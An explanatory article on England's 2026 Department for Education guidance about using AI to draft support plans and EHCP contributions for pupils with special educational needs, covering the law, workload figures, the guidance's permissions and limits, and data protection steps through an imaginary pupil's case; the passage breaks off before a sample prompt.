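# England's 2026 guidance on using AI to draft support plans for pupils with special educational needs

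## What are support plans and EHCPs, and who writes them?

About one pupil in five in England has special educational needs or disabilities (SEND). Most of these pupils get extra help that their school plans and pays for, and the school usually describes that help in its own document, called a support plan. A smaller group has an education, health and care plan (EHCP), a legally binding document that the local council writes. In May 2026 the Department for Education (DfE) told schools that artificial intelligence can help them draft support plans, and set tighter conditions for anything they write towards an EHCP. Both kinds of plan contain much the same information about what a child finds hard, what the adults hope the child will achieve, and what help the child needs to achieve it, but the law behind them is very different.

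### SEN support and the support plan

The *SEND code of practice* (2015), issued jointly by the DfE and the Department of Health, sets out the working rules for schools. It uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for guidance that schools have to consider and need a reason to depart from. Nearly everything it says about support plans is guidance of this second kind.

A pupil has special educational needs (SEN) when a learning difficulty or disability calls for provision different from, or additional to, what pupils of the same age normally get. Low attainment alone does not mean a pupil has SEN, and neither do difficulties that come only from learning English as an additional language. When a school decides that a pupil has SEN, it formally tells the parents and starts SEN support, the code's four-stage cycle of assess, plan, do and review.

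The class or subject teacher carries out the assessment with the special educational needs co-ordinator (SENCO), a qualified teacher whom every mainstream school must appoint to run its SEND work day to day. They draw on the teacher's experience of the pupil, past progress, the views of the parents and the pupil, and any advice from outside specialists. The teacher and SENCO then consult the parents and the pupil and agree on the help to give, the effect they expect it to have, and a date to review it. During this support, the class teacher stays responsible for the pupil, even if a teaching assistant or specialist delivers it in another room. At the review, staff and family check whether the help worked and change it if it did not. For some kinds of need, according to the *SEND code of practice*, the pupil's response to an intervention can be the most reliable way to understand the need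 more accurately, so a first plan is partly a guess that the school tests.

A support plan is the written record of this. One for a nine-year-old with a language difficulty might note that she loses track of instructions with more than two parts and set a target for the end of term. It might then list a small-group language session and a set of picture prompts, name the adult who runs the session, and give the date of the next meeting. The target should be specific, measurable and tied to a date. It should describe a change in the child, such as what speech therapy will let her do, rather than a service, such as three hours of therapy.

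Current law prescribes no format for these records. Under the code, schools decide how to keep them, provided they are accurate and up to date, parents get a copy of what was agreed at the meeting, and the staff who teach the pupil know what is in it. A note of the meeting would be enough, as would progress data with the relevant lines highlighted on a provision map, which is a chart of all the extra help a school runs. Before 2014, many schools wrote individual education plans (IEPs). The British Dyslexia Association's *SEND Code of Practice* lists these among the things that SEN support replaced, though some schools still use the name.

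Schools have a general duty, under section 66 of the Children and Families Act 2014, to use their "best endeavours" to secure the provision that a pupil's needs call for. The education magazine Tes has described SEN support as lacking "a statutory footing", which is true of the plan but not of this duty. A parent who thinks a support plan is poor, or that the school is ignoring it, can complain to the school but cannot appeal to a tribunal over the plan's contents.

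The plan can still be important later. If the pupil makes too little progress, the school or the parents can ask the council for an EHCP, and the council will expect evidence of what the school has already tried. *The SENCO Blueprint* (Bamsey, Barker and colleagues, 2025) explains that schools pay for SEN support from their own budgets, up to £6,000 a pupil, and that an EHCP makes top-up funding from the council possible. It suggests that this may make schools quick to apply.

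### The EHCP

The Children and Families Act 2014 introduced EHCPs, which cover children and young people up to age 25. A council must assess a child who has or may have SEN if the child may need provision through an EHCP. If the assessment shows that a plan is needed, the council must have one prepared and then maintain it. So councils write EHCPs, and schools contribute advice to them.

The Special Educational Needs and Disability Regulations 2014 set the timetable. The council has six weeks from a request to decide whether to assess. If it goes ahead, it must seek advice from the parents, the head teacher, a health professional, an educational psychologist, social care and anyone else the parents reasonably ask it to consult. An older report can replace new advice if its writer, the council and the parents all consider it sufficient. The council then sends the family a draft plan and gives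 them at least 15 days to comment, ask for a meeting and request a particular school. The final plan is due within 20 weeks of the original request. There are narrow exceptions, such as a long school closure or exceptional family circumstances.

Every EHCP has the same lettered sections, though councils lay them out differently:

| Section | What it contains |
|---|---|
| A | Views, interests and aspirations of the child and parents |
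| B | Special educational needs |
| C | Related health needs |
| D | Related social care needs |
| E | Outcomes sought |
| F | Special educational provision |
| G | Health provision |
| H1, H2 | Social care provision |
| I | The school or other placement |
| J | Needs and outcomes that any direct payment will meet |
| K | The advice from the assessment, as appendices |

The council officer who drafts the plan uses the school's advice as background, and the council then attaches that advice to the plan as Section K, where the family, the next school and possibly a tribunal will read it.

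Section F has the most legal force. Under section 42 of the *Children and Families Act 2014*, the council must secure the special educational provision that the plan specifies, unless the family has made suitable arrangements of its own. In *R (HXN) v Redbridge* (2024), the Administrative Court held that this duty is absolute and that a council cannot delegate it. The barristers' chambers 11KBW notes in its summary of the case that a council has no "best endeavours" defence and that a court can order it to perform the duty. A council therefore breaks the law if it fails to secure the provision in section F, even if it tried hard, while a school that tried hard but failed to deliver a support plan may well have met its general duty.

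The council must review the plan at least every 12 months, and it can require the school to hold the review meeting. Schools write for the EHCP process a second time at this review, reporting on progress and on what should change. Parents, or the young person, can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal (Special Educational Needs and Disability), usually called the SEND Tribunal, if the council refuses to assess or refuses to issue a plan. They can also appeal over the needs in section B, the provision in section F or the placement in section I. They usually have to consider mediation first. In 2025 families brought about 5,100 tribunal cases over refusals to assess, 1,700 over refusals to issue a plan and 3,700 over what a new plan contained, according to the Department for Education's *Education, health and care plans* (2026).

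### Why the wording has to be specific

The duty to provide what a plan specifies is absolute, but it does little for the pupil if the plan is vague. Under the *SEND code of practice*, provision in section F must therefore be "detailed and specific" and should normally be quantified, for example by the type, hours and frequency of support and the expertise of the person giving it. Section F must include provision for each need in section B.

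The courts had reached the same position years before EHCPs existed. *The Quantification and Specification again…*, by the law firm Boyes Turner, traces the test to *L v Clarke and Somerset* (1998), which required wording so clear that it leaves "no room for doubt" about what the council has decided. The Upper Tribunal repeated the point in 2018, in a case against Oxfordshire, and applied it even to children in special schools, where a council might argue that staff can work out the details themselves. The *EHC Plan Checklist* (2023) from IPSEA, a charity that gives families legal advice on SEND, bases the rule on the Act's word "specified", which case law treats as ruling out vagueness.

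"Access to speech therapy" is the standard example of wording that is too vague. A child with that line in section F might see a therapist every week or once a year, and the council could claim to have complied either way. *Choosing AI for EHCP work*, a page by Imosphere, which sells EHCP software to councils, gives a better example in which a qualified therapist sets a programme and reviews it each term, and a trained teaching assistant delivers it for 20 minutes, four times a week. A parent can count those sessions and, if half of them do not happen, can show that the council is in breach. Even this version does not specify how long the therapist spends with the child or whether the sessions are one-to-one, and a careful lawyer would challenge those gaps.

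The word "normally" leaves some room, and the code accepts that a child's changing needs may call for flexibility. But the default is to specify hours and frequency, and this affects what schools need to write. If a school writes only "regular adult support", the council officer must either ask how much or put a vague line into a binding document. Support plans have no equivalent rule, so a vague sentence in one is poor practice but doesn't put anyone in breach of a statutory duty to deliver the support.

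### How many plans, and who does the paperwork

In January 2026, schools in England had 1,319,780 pupils on SEN support (14.8% of all pupils) and another 538,547 with EHCPs (6.0%), according to the Department for Education's *Special educational needs in England*, published that June. The number on SEN support has risen by a third since 2016, while the number with EHCPs has more than doubled. Seven in ten pupils with SEN still have no EHCP and depend on whatever support their school plans and provides.

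The total number of EHCPs is higher, at 718,838, because it also includes young people at college, children educated at home and others outside the school census. It rose by 12.5% in a year, the steepest rise since EHCPs began. Councils are not keeping up. In 2025 they issued 46.1% of new plans within 20 weeks, down from 60.4% in 2019 (both figures exclude cases where a legal exception applied), and one in ten took more than a year. Councils also completed only 56.8% of the 597,000 reviews due to finish in 2025.

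These numbers mean a lot of writing. Councils issued 110,708 new plans in 2025, and the reviews they did complete led to about 200,000 decisions to amend an existing plan. Under the code, schools should meet the parents of each child on SEN support at least three times a year and keep a record of what they agree. If all schools did this, they would produce nearly four million records a year.

The SENCO does much of the school's share of the work, which includes keeping the SEN records, advising colleagues and dealing with the council. In most primary schools, the SENCO also teaches. The code tells schools to give SENCOs enough time and administrative support for the job, but few seem to have it. A Teacher Tapp poll for Tes' *Only 6 per cent of Sendcos can complete their tasks* (2025) found that 55% worked beyond their normal hours to finish their administrative work and 39% pushed tasks into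 the following week. In the National Education Union's *State of education* survey, from early 2025, 64% of the 625 SENCOs who replied called their workload unmanageable most or all of the time, rising to 74% in secondary schools. Trade unions and the education press have an interest in workload stories, but the complaint is not new. In Bath Spa University's *National SENCO Workload Survey Report* (2020), 74% of SENCOs said that administration took up most of the time their school set aside for the role.

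Software that turns notes into a draft plan would clearly appeal to these people, but it is less clear how much it could reduce their workload. In *Burnt out and isolated*, Hannah Moloney, a SENCO of 14 years, told Schools Week that gathering the information for a single EHCP takes days of phone calls, meetings and contact with specialists, most of it before anyone starts to write. Nicole Dempsey, who directs SEND work at a trust of 17 schools, told Tes that the job involves "paperwork with purpose", which requires knowledge of the child, the school and the law. She doubts that cutting the administration would reduce workload much while other staff leave SEND to one person.

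The government's February 2026 white paper proposed a legal duty to write an Individual Support Plan for every child with SEND. In a survey by the law firm Browne Jacobson, nine in ten school and trust leaders said the SEND reforms would add to their workload, and 76% expected a significant increase. Eichler (2026) reported these results in *Most school leaders say SEND reforms will increase workload, survey finds* on 19 May, the day the DfE published its updated AI guidance.

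## What does the May 2026 guidance allow, and what does it rule out?

The guidance that the DfE updated on 19 May 2026 is a training course for school and college staff, with videos, transcripts, slides and quizzes. The part about support plans fills about two pages of one transcript. The presenter tells staff that AI can help them write the first version of a support plan, but that people must make the important decisions about each pupil. The wording on EHCPs is less clear. Read closely, it lets a school use AI to write a first draft of what it sends the council, as long as a qualified person then reviews that draft properly. Schools Week summarised the wording as a ban on AI writing EHCPs, which goes further than the text.

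### Who wrote the guidance, and does it bind schools?

Chiltern Learning Trust, which runs a group of schools, developed the course with the Chartered College of Teaching, the professional body for teachers. The DfE funded it, according to the College's *Safe and effective use of AI in education*. The first version came out on 10 June 2025, and the May 2026 update is for the 2026 to 2027 school year.

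The course has four modules for all staff and a separate toolkit for leaders. Schools can adapt the materials for individual or group study, but the Department for Education's *Using AI in education settings* (2025) tells everyone to use Module 3, on safety, however experienced they are. Staff can also take a multiple-choice test for a certificate. Module 4 covers uses of AI, and its third video, on inclusion and accessibility, contains nearly all the course's material on SEND paperwork.

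The update draws on a survey of more than 500 teachers and adds over 20 interviews with practitioners, new research articles and case studies. Kenney reported these figures in the Schools Week article *DfE guidance suggests schools use AI to draft SEND support plans* and put total downloads since June 2025 at more than 44,000. A survey like this can show what teachers want from AI and what worries them, but not whether an AI-drafted support plan is any good. The one trial the presenter cites in Module 4's videos on teaching and inclusion was about preparing lessons.

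The guidance covers England only. Northern Ireland's Department of Education published its own circular, *Guidance for education professionals on the use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), eight days before the English update.

The government website files Module 4 under "Guidance", which makes it sound weightier than it is. On the same page, the Department for Education's *Use cases of generative AI in education* (2025) describes "free support materials" and warns that what suits one school may not suit another. Two ministers described the course similarly in written answers to Parliament. Stephen Morgan, in *Education* (2025), called it "a toolkit for all educators" that accompanies the DfE's policy paper on AI, and Olivia Bailey, in *Schools* (2026), listed "clear guidance" and "online support materials" separately. The SEND association nasen referred to "training modules"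 in *Artificial Intelligence guidance for schools updated*.

The course does not have the legal standing of the SEND code of practice. A school does not break the law just by ignoring the course, but it may well break another rule, because data protection law applies regardless of the training. In the Department for Education's Module 3, the presenter also refers staff to the statutory guidance *Keeping children safe in education* and says the module's advice "is not meant to replace your safeguarding training".

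The course is still good evidence of what the DfE wants. The department's formal position is in a policy paper, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023), which it has revised several times and which its 2026 toolkit for leaders is meant to reflect. Schools should also check their tools against the department's product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2025), written mainly for the companies that make the tools. A head teacher can turn any of the advice into a rule for staff by writing it into the school's AI policy.

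### What staff may use AI for

The list of permitted SEND paperwork is a single sentence in the third video of the Department for Education's *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026). AI can help staff to:

- draft initial versions of support plans
- summarise information from several sources
- draft guides for colleagues on supporting particular needs
- produce template letters and other communications

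The guidance's stated purpose is to cut administration for SENCOs, teachers and teaching assistants. For example, before meeting the parents of the nine-year-old with a language difficulty from the previous section, her SENCO could ask an approved tool for a one-page summary of an old speech therapy report and last year's plan. After the meeting, the SENCO could give the tool the meeting record and the class teacher's notes, and get back a draft that sets out the girl's needs, the target, the agreed help and the review date.

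The video includes only one worked example for SEND paperwork, and it involves no individual pupil. A member of staff uploads a general guide on reading difficulties and the school's teaching framework, then asks for a page of classroom strategies for pupils with dyslexia, arranged by the stages of a lesson. They instruct the tool to keep the advice generic and to remind colleagues to read each pupil's own support plan. A suitable expert checks the page before it goes to a staff meeting or to supply teachers. The video gives no matching prompt for a support plan, although the headline was about that use. The presenter refers viewers to the slides for further examples.

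Two other passages come closer to describing work on a real pupil's file. Chris Loveday, vice principal of Barton Peveril Sixth Form, describes a system his college built for students with access arrangements, such as extra time in exams. It uses information sent by their previous schools to fill in the college's forms and student records. In the next video, on administration, a teaching assistant photographs handwritten notes from several sessions with a reading group and asks an approved tool to group them by pupil, pick out progress and difficulties, and flag anything that needs follow-up. The teaching assistant then checks the result and adds whatever is missing. A SENCO needs this kind of summary for the review stage of SEN support.

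Staff can also use AI to transcribe and summarise meetings, provided everyone present knows about the recording and somebody checks the summary before sharing it. These conditions would apply to a review meeting with parents. For anything involving pupils' SEND information, staff need a school-approved tool that does not learn from uploads, and they should consult the school's data protection officer first.

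### What staff should not use AI for

The presenter then gives five uses of generative AI that "would not be appropriate". Some of them come with an exception:

| Inappropriate use | Exception |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a pupil has a special educational need | None |
| Determining a pupil's provision or placement | None |
| Writing or finalising statutory documents, such as EHCP contributions | With significant professional review |
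| Providing support for social, emotional and mental health needs | AI may point pupils to services |
| Anything involving sensitive personal data | With appropriate approvals and safeguards |

The rule on identifying needs is fairly easy to apply. The course also teaches staff that AI can help them look for patterns in attendance and attainment, so a tool might flag a pupil who has fallen behind. The teacher and SENCO would still have to assess that pupil and decide whether the cause is a special educational need.

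The rule on provision is harder to reconcile with the permission to draft support plans, because provision is a large part of a support plan. If the teacher, the SENCO and the parents have agreed on a small-group language session and the tool only writes it down, people have determined the provision. If the SENCO instead uploads a therapist's report and asks for a plan, the tool will probably fill in the provision as well, and its suggestion will probably look sensible. A SENCO who accepts it without much thought has made the decision only formally, and nothing in the video indicates how much thought is enough. The sequence in the SEND code avoids this problem because staff consult the family and agree on the help before they write it up.

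Targets raise a similar difficulty. In Module 4's video on teaching, the presenter tells staff not to use AI for "summative judgements or predictions about student attainment or progress". An end-of-term target is not quite a prediction, but setting one requires judging how far the child can get by then, which should be done by someone who has taught her.

The rule on social, emotional and mental health is based on the view that such support needs "human connection and professional expertise", which rules out using a chatbot as a counsellor. It doesn't obviously stop a SENCO from using AI to help write a support plan for an anxious pupil, as long as people decide on the support and provide it.

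### What changed from the 2025 version

Schools already had much of the permission that made headlines in May 2026, when guidance allowed them to use AI to draft support plans. In a short video on personalised learning in the Department for Education's *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2025), the presenter described AI as especially useful for learners with special educational needs and told staff that it could help with "generating personalised learning plans, whilst maintaining human oversight and decision making".

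"Personalised learning plans" may have meant support plans, or a sequence of lessons matched to one pupil's level. But the passage was largely about pupils with SEND, so a SENCO who had been drafting support plans with AI since the summer of 2025 could reasonably have cited it to justify the practice.

The 2025 version contained very little about limits. Its video on personalised learning did not mention EHCPs or list inappropriate SEND uses. The clearest warning in Module 4 about pupils' records came from Miles Berry, a professor of computing education interviewed in the video on administration, who said schools should not submit "pupil-level data to any of these AI engines". By 2026, the presenter said staff could process some information about individual pupils in approved tools.

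The update made the permission explicit and added most of the restrictions. The guidance now names support plans, SENCOs and EHCP contributions, as well as the five inappropriate uses. The new video also has much more on choosing tools for a particular child, including advice to describe a pupil's needs in a prompt instead of giving a diagnosis.

The requirement for human review predates both versions. The Department for Education's policy paper, as it stood in October 2023, already required professional judgement to check anything generative AI produced. It also made whoever produces a document, and their organisation, responsible for its quality, whatever tools they used. The 2026 course repeats that general rule for EHCP contributions and adds the word "significant".

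### Does the guidance ban AI from writing EHCPs?

The Schools Week report said below its headline that leaders were "urged" not to let AI "draft statutory documents like EHCPs", and its second paragraph said not to let AI write them. Many readers will have missed Kenney's fuller advice further down, which was to avoid using AI to write EHCP contributions "without a significant professional review".

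The short version omits the condition about review and the word "contributions". Schools only send advice for EHCPs, so a course for school staff has no reason to forbid staff from writing the plans themselves. The course does not regulate how council officers use AI.

A school may use AI to produce a first draft of its contribution. Just before listing inappropriate uses, the presenter says that three kinds of work "must remain human-led": "Individual Education Plans, EHCP contributions and decisions about interventions". The presenter then allows AI to support "the administrative aspects of this work", such as "summarising documents and generating first drafts". Suitably qualified staff still make the professional decisions.

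A strict reading of the guidance requires a person to write the EHCP contribution from the first line and allows AI to help only with related tasks, such as summarising old reports. A loose reading allows AI to produce a complete first draft, as long as a qualified person then checks it, corrects it and makes every decision in it.

| Task | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise existing reports on a pupil | Allowed | Allowed |
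| Draft a support plan | Allowed, but doubtful if the school calls it an IEP | Allowed |
| Draft an EHCP contribution | Not allowed | Allowed, with significant professional review |
| Send the council an AI draft after a quick proofread | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Let AI settle the hours of support | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The wording gives some support to the strict reading. The presenter's list of what AI can help draft includes support plans but not EHCP contributions. The entry in the list of inappropriate uses covers "writing or finalising", so it applies to first drafts as well as final versions. A text first drafted by a language model is also not "human-led" in the most natural sense of the phrase.

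But the loose reading, that AI may draft EHCP contributions, fits the passage better. In the sentence about first drafts, "this work" refers back to the three kinds of work just named, and EHCP contributions are one of them.

Individual Education Plans (IEPs) are the other difficulty for the strict reading. Some schools call their support plans IEPs, and the law does not distinguish the two. The presenter says that AI can help draft support plans, then shortly afterwards calls IEPs human-led. If "human-led" meant that a person must write the first draft, schools could use AI to draft a support plan but not the same document when it is called an IEP. The writers may have had a distinction in mind, but the video doesn't give one. A simpler reading is that a document can be human-led even if AI drafted it first. If that applies to IEPs, it should also apply to EHCP contributions, which the presenter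 mentions in the same sentence.

The condition in the list also suggests that AI may draft statutory documents if a professional reviews them properly. The list rules out using AI to decide whether a pupil has SEN or to determine provision, with no exceptions. For statutory documents, it adds "without significant professional review", which would be unnecessary if AI could not write them at all. In the video on teaching, the presenter similarly urges care over AI-written reports for people outside the school "without thorough review and adaptation", and a school's advice to the council is a report of that kind.

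The interview placed directly after the list is a further hint that the list was not meant to ban AI drafting. Peter Reeves, head of digital education at Abingdon House School, begins with EHCPs and says that AI can be "really beneficial helping us with that". He wants schools to spend the time they save on the conversations at annual reviews, which in his experience produce ideas that nobody had beforehand. He also warns that the process stops being personal if AI takes over too much. His opinion is not DfE policy, but it would be odd to place it right after a ban on AI drafting.

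Others in the sector already describe AI's role in the looser way. *Using AI to transform personalised learning for pupils with SEND*, a post on the website of the NEU, a teaching union, lists "drafting EHCP evidence and annual review preparation" among the things AI can support when staff use it properly. The practice therefore has open supporters, but the post doesn't settle what the DfE meant.

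### What the loose reading still requires

Even on the loose reading, a school can't just generate a contribution and send it. Suppose the nine-year-old's school is writing its advice for an EHCP assessment. The SENCO gives an approved tool two terms of session notes and the last support plan, and the resulting draft says the pupil "has made good progress and would benefit from regular adult support". The SENCO has to check the claim of progress against the notes. They also have to replace "regular adult support", which is too vague for section F, with a type of help and a number of sessions. Choosing these is a judgement about provision, one of the judgements staff may not leave to AI. If the tool suggests a precise figure, such as three sessions a week, someone who knows the child still has to decide whether it is right.

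A school following the strict reading would ask the tool only to summarise the session notes, and the SENCO would write the paragraph. This is close to having the tool draft the paragraph, since a good summary already contains much of what the paragraph needs. But the SENCO would make the first attempt at saying what the child needs, and would have to form a view to do so. With a finished draft, the SENCO could accept the tool's view simply because they didn't disagree with it.

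That is a fair reason for a school to adopt the strict reading as its own policy, and nothing in the guidance prevents it, though it takes some extra writing time. A school that prefers the loose reading has to decide for itself what a "significant" review involves, because the video doesn't define one, list points to check or require a record that the review took place. The video also doesn't explain who counts as "suitably qualified". The SENCO is the obvious person for most of a school's advice, but a draft that summarises an educational psychologist's findings may need someone who can tell whether the summary has changed their meaning. The closest guidance is in the leaders' toolkit, where the Department for Education asks heads to judge how well equipped their staff are to check AI output, and warns that trainees and early-career teachers may not be ready to do it. That advice is about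 lesson materials, but it applies at least as strongly to a document that a tribunal might read.

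## How would a school draft a support plan, and what pupil information may it use?

Filip is an imaginary nine-year-old in Year 5 at a primary school with 210 pupils and one class in each year. He follows stories easily when an adult reads them aloud and he is good at maths, but he reads slowly and guesses at long words. His family speaks Polish at home. He has the same trouble reading Polish, so his teacher and the SENCO doubt that learning English is the cause. A specialist teacher who saw him last year wrote that his results were consistent with dyslexia.

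In January, the class teacher and the SENCO met Filip and his parents and agreed on extra help. The SENCO now has two pages of notes and wants an AI tool to turn them into a one-page support plan.

The Department for Education's *The safe and effective use of AI in education Module 4* (2026) gives staff a method for this kind of work called FACTS, in which they should focus the prompt, analyse the output, check it for bias, tailor it to their setting and strengthen the prompt for next time. None of the five steps covers data protection, so the SENCO has to deal with that before she starts on the prompt. Most of the data protection work concerns the tool rather than Filip, and the school can reuse it for later plans.

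### Choosing a tool

The SENCO should start with the tools the school already provides. In the Department for Education's *The safe and effective use of AI in education Module 3* (2026), the presenter strongly recommends that staff use only these, because the school's leaders and data protection staff should have checked them. Free chatbots and personal accounts often lack the same protections, and their makers may use what people type to train models. If a colleague has already pasted a pupil's notes into one, the school may have had a data breach, and the colleague should tell the data protection officer promptly.

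If the school has no suitable product, the SENCO can propose one. Irina Kovacs, who teaches art and English at Challney High School for Boys, describes doing this for an image generator. She read the terms of several products to see what happened to pupils' data, then proposed two or three to her IT department, which sent them to the academy trust. The trust approved one.

The DfE's product safety standards, updated in January 2026, give the school a basis for questioning a vendor. Some apply only to products that pupils use themselves, such as the standards on filtering harmful content and on emotional development. A tool for drafting support plans is for staff, so the school can concentrate on security, privacy, intellectual property, testing and governance. For Filip's plan, it would want to know:

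- whether the vendor trains or improves its models with what staff enter
- where the vendor processes the data, and what protects it outside the UK or EU
- whether the school can limit which staff see a pupil's information
- whether the vendor tests each new version of the model before release
- how the school can complain and get a safety problem fixed

The Department for Education's standards allow a vendor to train on personal data if it has confirmed a lawful basis for doing so. For SEND paperwork, the course rules out tools that learn from uploads. A product could therefore meet the standards on training and still be unsuitable, so the school should get a commitment in the contract that the tool will not learn from uploads.

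Some vendors publish their own responses to the standards. Teachmate (2026), which reports more than 380,000 users of its AI platform for teachers, has posted a table covering each standard. Teachmate correctly notes that the filtering standard does not apply to a service for teachers. Its chief executive and technology chief worked with the DfE on developing the standards, so they should know them well, but the table is still a company's assessment of its own product. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten educational technology platforms in 2025 and 2026, told Parliament that document-based checks do not show whether a system operates safely in real conditions. It wants independent audits of how the systems behave.

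A primary school can't audit a language model, so for now it has to rely heavily on the vendor's paperwork. The DfE is consulting on a certification scheme that could help. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the department would run the scheme and that ministers may make it compulsory if too few companies join. The plan followed a report by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which found recurring gaps in compliance. According to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026), the proposals cover SEND platforms and schools' record systems.

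### Consulting the DPO and assessing the risks

Filip's notes are personal data, which means information about an identifiable living person. Under the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, the school is the controller of that data because it decides why and how to use it. The vendor is a processor if it handles the notes only on the school's instructions, under a written contract. If the vendor used the notes to improve its own product, it would be acting for its own purposes and would become a controller for that use. The school would then need a lawful reason to hand over the notes.

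The school also needs a lawful basis for its own use of the notes. The Module 3 presenter lists six: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task and legitimate interests. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a seventh, recognised legitimate interest. A state school would normally rely on public task, which covers work that an organisation does as part of its official functions. Consent fits badly here because parents must be free to refuse or change their minds, and the school has to support Filip either way.

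The law protects special category data, which include information about health and ethnic origin, more strictly than other personal data. The Key's *'Special category' data under the UK GDPR* explains that a school must meet one extra condition to use them. For a support plan, the likely condition is "substantial public interest", under Article 9(2)(g) of the UK GDPR. The school must then find a matching purpose in Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018, and for most of those purposes it needs a written policy on how it protects the data. The Department for Education's *Privacy information* gives the same two reasons, public task and substantial public interest, for the data the department uses to fund schools. A school's purpose is different, so it should check the conditions for itself rather than copy the department's wording.

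SEND information is not a special category of data in its own right. On a strict reading of the law, a comment on Filip's reading speed is ordinary personal data, while a line about epilepsy medication would clearly be health data, which is a special category. The dyslexia comment is harder to classify, but the UK GDPR's explanatory text includes disability under health, so a careful school would treat it as health data. The Department for Education's *What data protection means for schools* advises schools to treat all personal data about pupils with SEND as special category data, which avoids the need to classify each detail. SWGfL, an online safety charity, recommends comparable safeguards even where the strict definition may not apply. This is sensible for support plans because a single page can easily contain both kinds of information.

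The DPO can then help the school complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the law requires when a use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The course's Module 3 presenter first says a school's checks on a tool "may include" a DPIA, but later says every tool should have one. The presenter also tells staff not to enter personal data until the DPO has advised that it is safe and a full assessment has taken place. Since Filip's school would be putting children's SEND information into a fairly new kind of software, it should follow the stricter advice and complete a DPIA.

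The school carries out the DPIA for a tool and a use, so it doesn't need a new one for each pupil. The DPIA should describe what staff will enter and why, what could go wrong for the children, and what the school will do about it. Staff might upload whole files when half a page would do, so the school could allow only short notes. Colleagues with no reason to see Filip's plan might open it, so the school could restrict access to the SENCO and his teacher. A false statement about a child might end up in his record, so two people could check each draft. The SENCO has to describe the use accurately, because an assessment written for lesson planning doesn't cover support plans.

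The Department for Education also expects developers to carry out their own DPIA and keep it up to date for the life of the product. A school can ask to see it but still needs its own, since the developer doesn't know what staff will enter. Schools should recheck approved products from time to time. As companies build AI into ordinary office software, staff may find it hard to tell which of their files the AI can read.

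Filip and his parents should know about the AI before the SENCO uses it on his notes. According to the Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) and data protection in schools*, a school's privacy notice must cover how AI tools collect, process and store data, including data nobody typed in, such as the school's location and IP address. The Module 3 presenter also wants schools to tell pupils, in language they can understand, when AI will use their data and what to do if they are unhappy about it. The January meeting was a good time to tell Filip and his parents.

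If the DPO advises against the plan, the SENCO can still ask the tool for a blank template, then type in Filip's details on the school's own system.

### Preparing the notes

Suppose the DPO agrees. Under the data minimisation principle, the SENCO should use only the information she needs for the task, so she cuts her two pages to half a page. She takes out Filip's name, date of birth and home language, and the comment about dyslexia. His home language was important when staff were working out why he struggles to read, but the tool can set out the agreed help without it.

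She also leaves out the specialist teacher's report and copies across only the findings she needs. This keeps most of Filip's test results out of the tool. It also avoids a copyright problem, because the specialist or her employer owns the report, and the Module 3 presenter tells staff not to share copyrighted material with an AI tool without the owner's permission.

The SENCO calls Filip "Pupil A". In the administration video, the Department for Education similarly suggests replacing names with numbers such as "child572" and removing geographic and personal details. It also gives the example of an administrator who asks a free tool to word an email about a child's behaviour and adds the name afterwards. Removing the name limits the damage if the text leaks, but it doesn't make the notes anonymous. They are still Filip's personal data because the school knows who Pupil A is, and other people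 may be able to work it out.

Suppose the SENCO had left in more detail and described a Year 5 pupil on SEN support who has reading difficulties and speaks Polish at home. The table shows roughly how many pupils at Filip's school would fit this description. It uses the national share of pupils on SEN support and invented but plausible figures for the last two rows.

| Detail | Share assumed | Pupils who fit |
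|---|---|---|
| Attends the school | – | 210 |
| Is in Year 5 | One class in seven | 30 |
| Is on SEN support | 14.8% | 4.4 |
| Has mainly reading difficulties | Half of those | 2.2 |
| Speaks Polish at home | One in 15 | 0.15 |

A figure of 0.15 means that most classes like this one would have no such pupil. The note describes a real child, so at least one pupil fits, and the chance that any of his 29 classmates also fits is about 13%. The calculation treats the details as unrelated, which is a simplification. Anyone who knows the class could identify him with fair confidence without being told his name, date of birth or even sex.

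The same description would probably fit hundreds of Year 5 pupils across England, so leaving out the school's name makes the pupil much harder to identify if only the text leaks. It helps less with the vendor, which may know the school from the SENCO's account or the location data the tool collects.

Removing the home language and the diagnosis makes Filip harder to identify, but a good support plan needs other details that make it easier again. Victoria Hedlund, a researcher on AI bias who appears in both modules, advises staff to describe the particular child's preferences, strengths and needs so that the tool doesn't rely on a stereotype. Many pupils have dyslexia, but far fewer fit the description of a child who loves football statistics, reads short words accurately and missed eight of last term's 30 reading sessions. The notes that produce the best draft are therefore also the easiest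 to trace to a child. The school has to rely mainly on the tool and the contract to protect the pupil, though removing names also helps.

### Does the guidance let staff enter this information?

The course gives inconsistent advice about entering pupil information into AI tools. In the inclusion video, the Department for Education tells staff to be "extremely cautious" about entering anything about individual learners. In the teaching video, the presenter tells them never to enter students' personal data, including SEND information, unless someone has advised them that it is safe.

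Yet the teaching video also includes a sample prompt for a Year 8 biology lesson in which the teacher mentions three students with reading difficulties and attaches the strategies that work best for each. Those strategies are SEND information about three children in a known class. The presenter warns staff just before the sample not to share personal information about a student whose needs they are planning for, and says just after it that they would need an approved tool that does not train on their data. The presenter doesn't suggest removing names or consulting the DPO at that point.

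The administration video has a similar problem. The presenter tells staff never to enter names or addresses into generative AI, then describes the teaching assistant with the handwritten notes, who asks the tool for a summary grouped by pupil. The tool could do that only if the notes included names or some other label for each child.

The two sets of statements are consistent if the ban is the default and approved tools are an exception, subject to the data protection officer's advice and a data protection impact assessment. The closing summary in Module 3 supports this reading. The permission to draft support plans also depends on it, because a plan with no information about a pupil is just a template. But a teacher who watched only one of the videos could easily learn the ban without the exception, or the exception without the ban. A school would do better to state in one sentence of its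 own AI policy which tools staff may use with pupil information, and for which tasks.

### Writing the prompt

A hurried SENCO might write:

> Write a support plan for Filip, a Polish boy in Year 5 with dyslexia.

This gives the tool his name, his background and an unconfirmed diagnosis, but nothing about how he reads. The tool would have to rely on what plans for children with dyslexia usually contain. It would also choose the help, which people should decide. The course advises describing needs instead. Peter Reeves, of Abingdon House School, suggests thinking about a pupil's reading age, interests and way of working, and whether images or text suit the pupil better.

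A better prompt is longer, mostly because it includes the notes:

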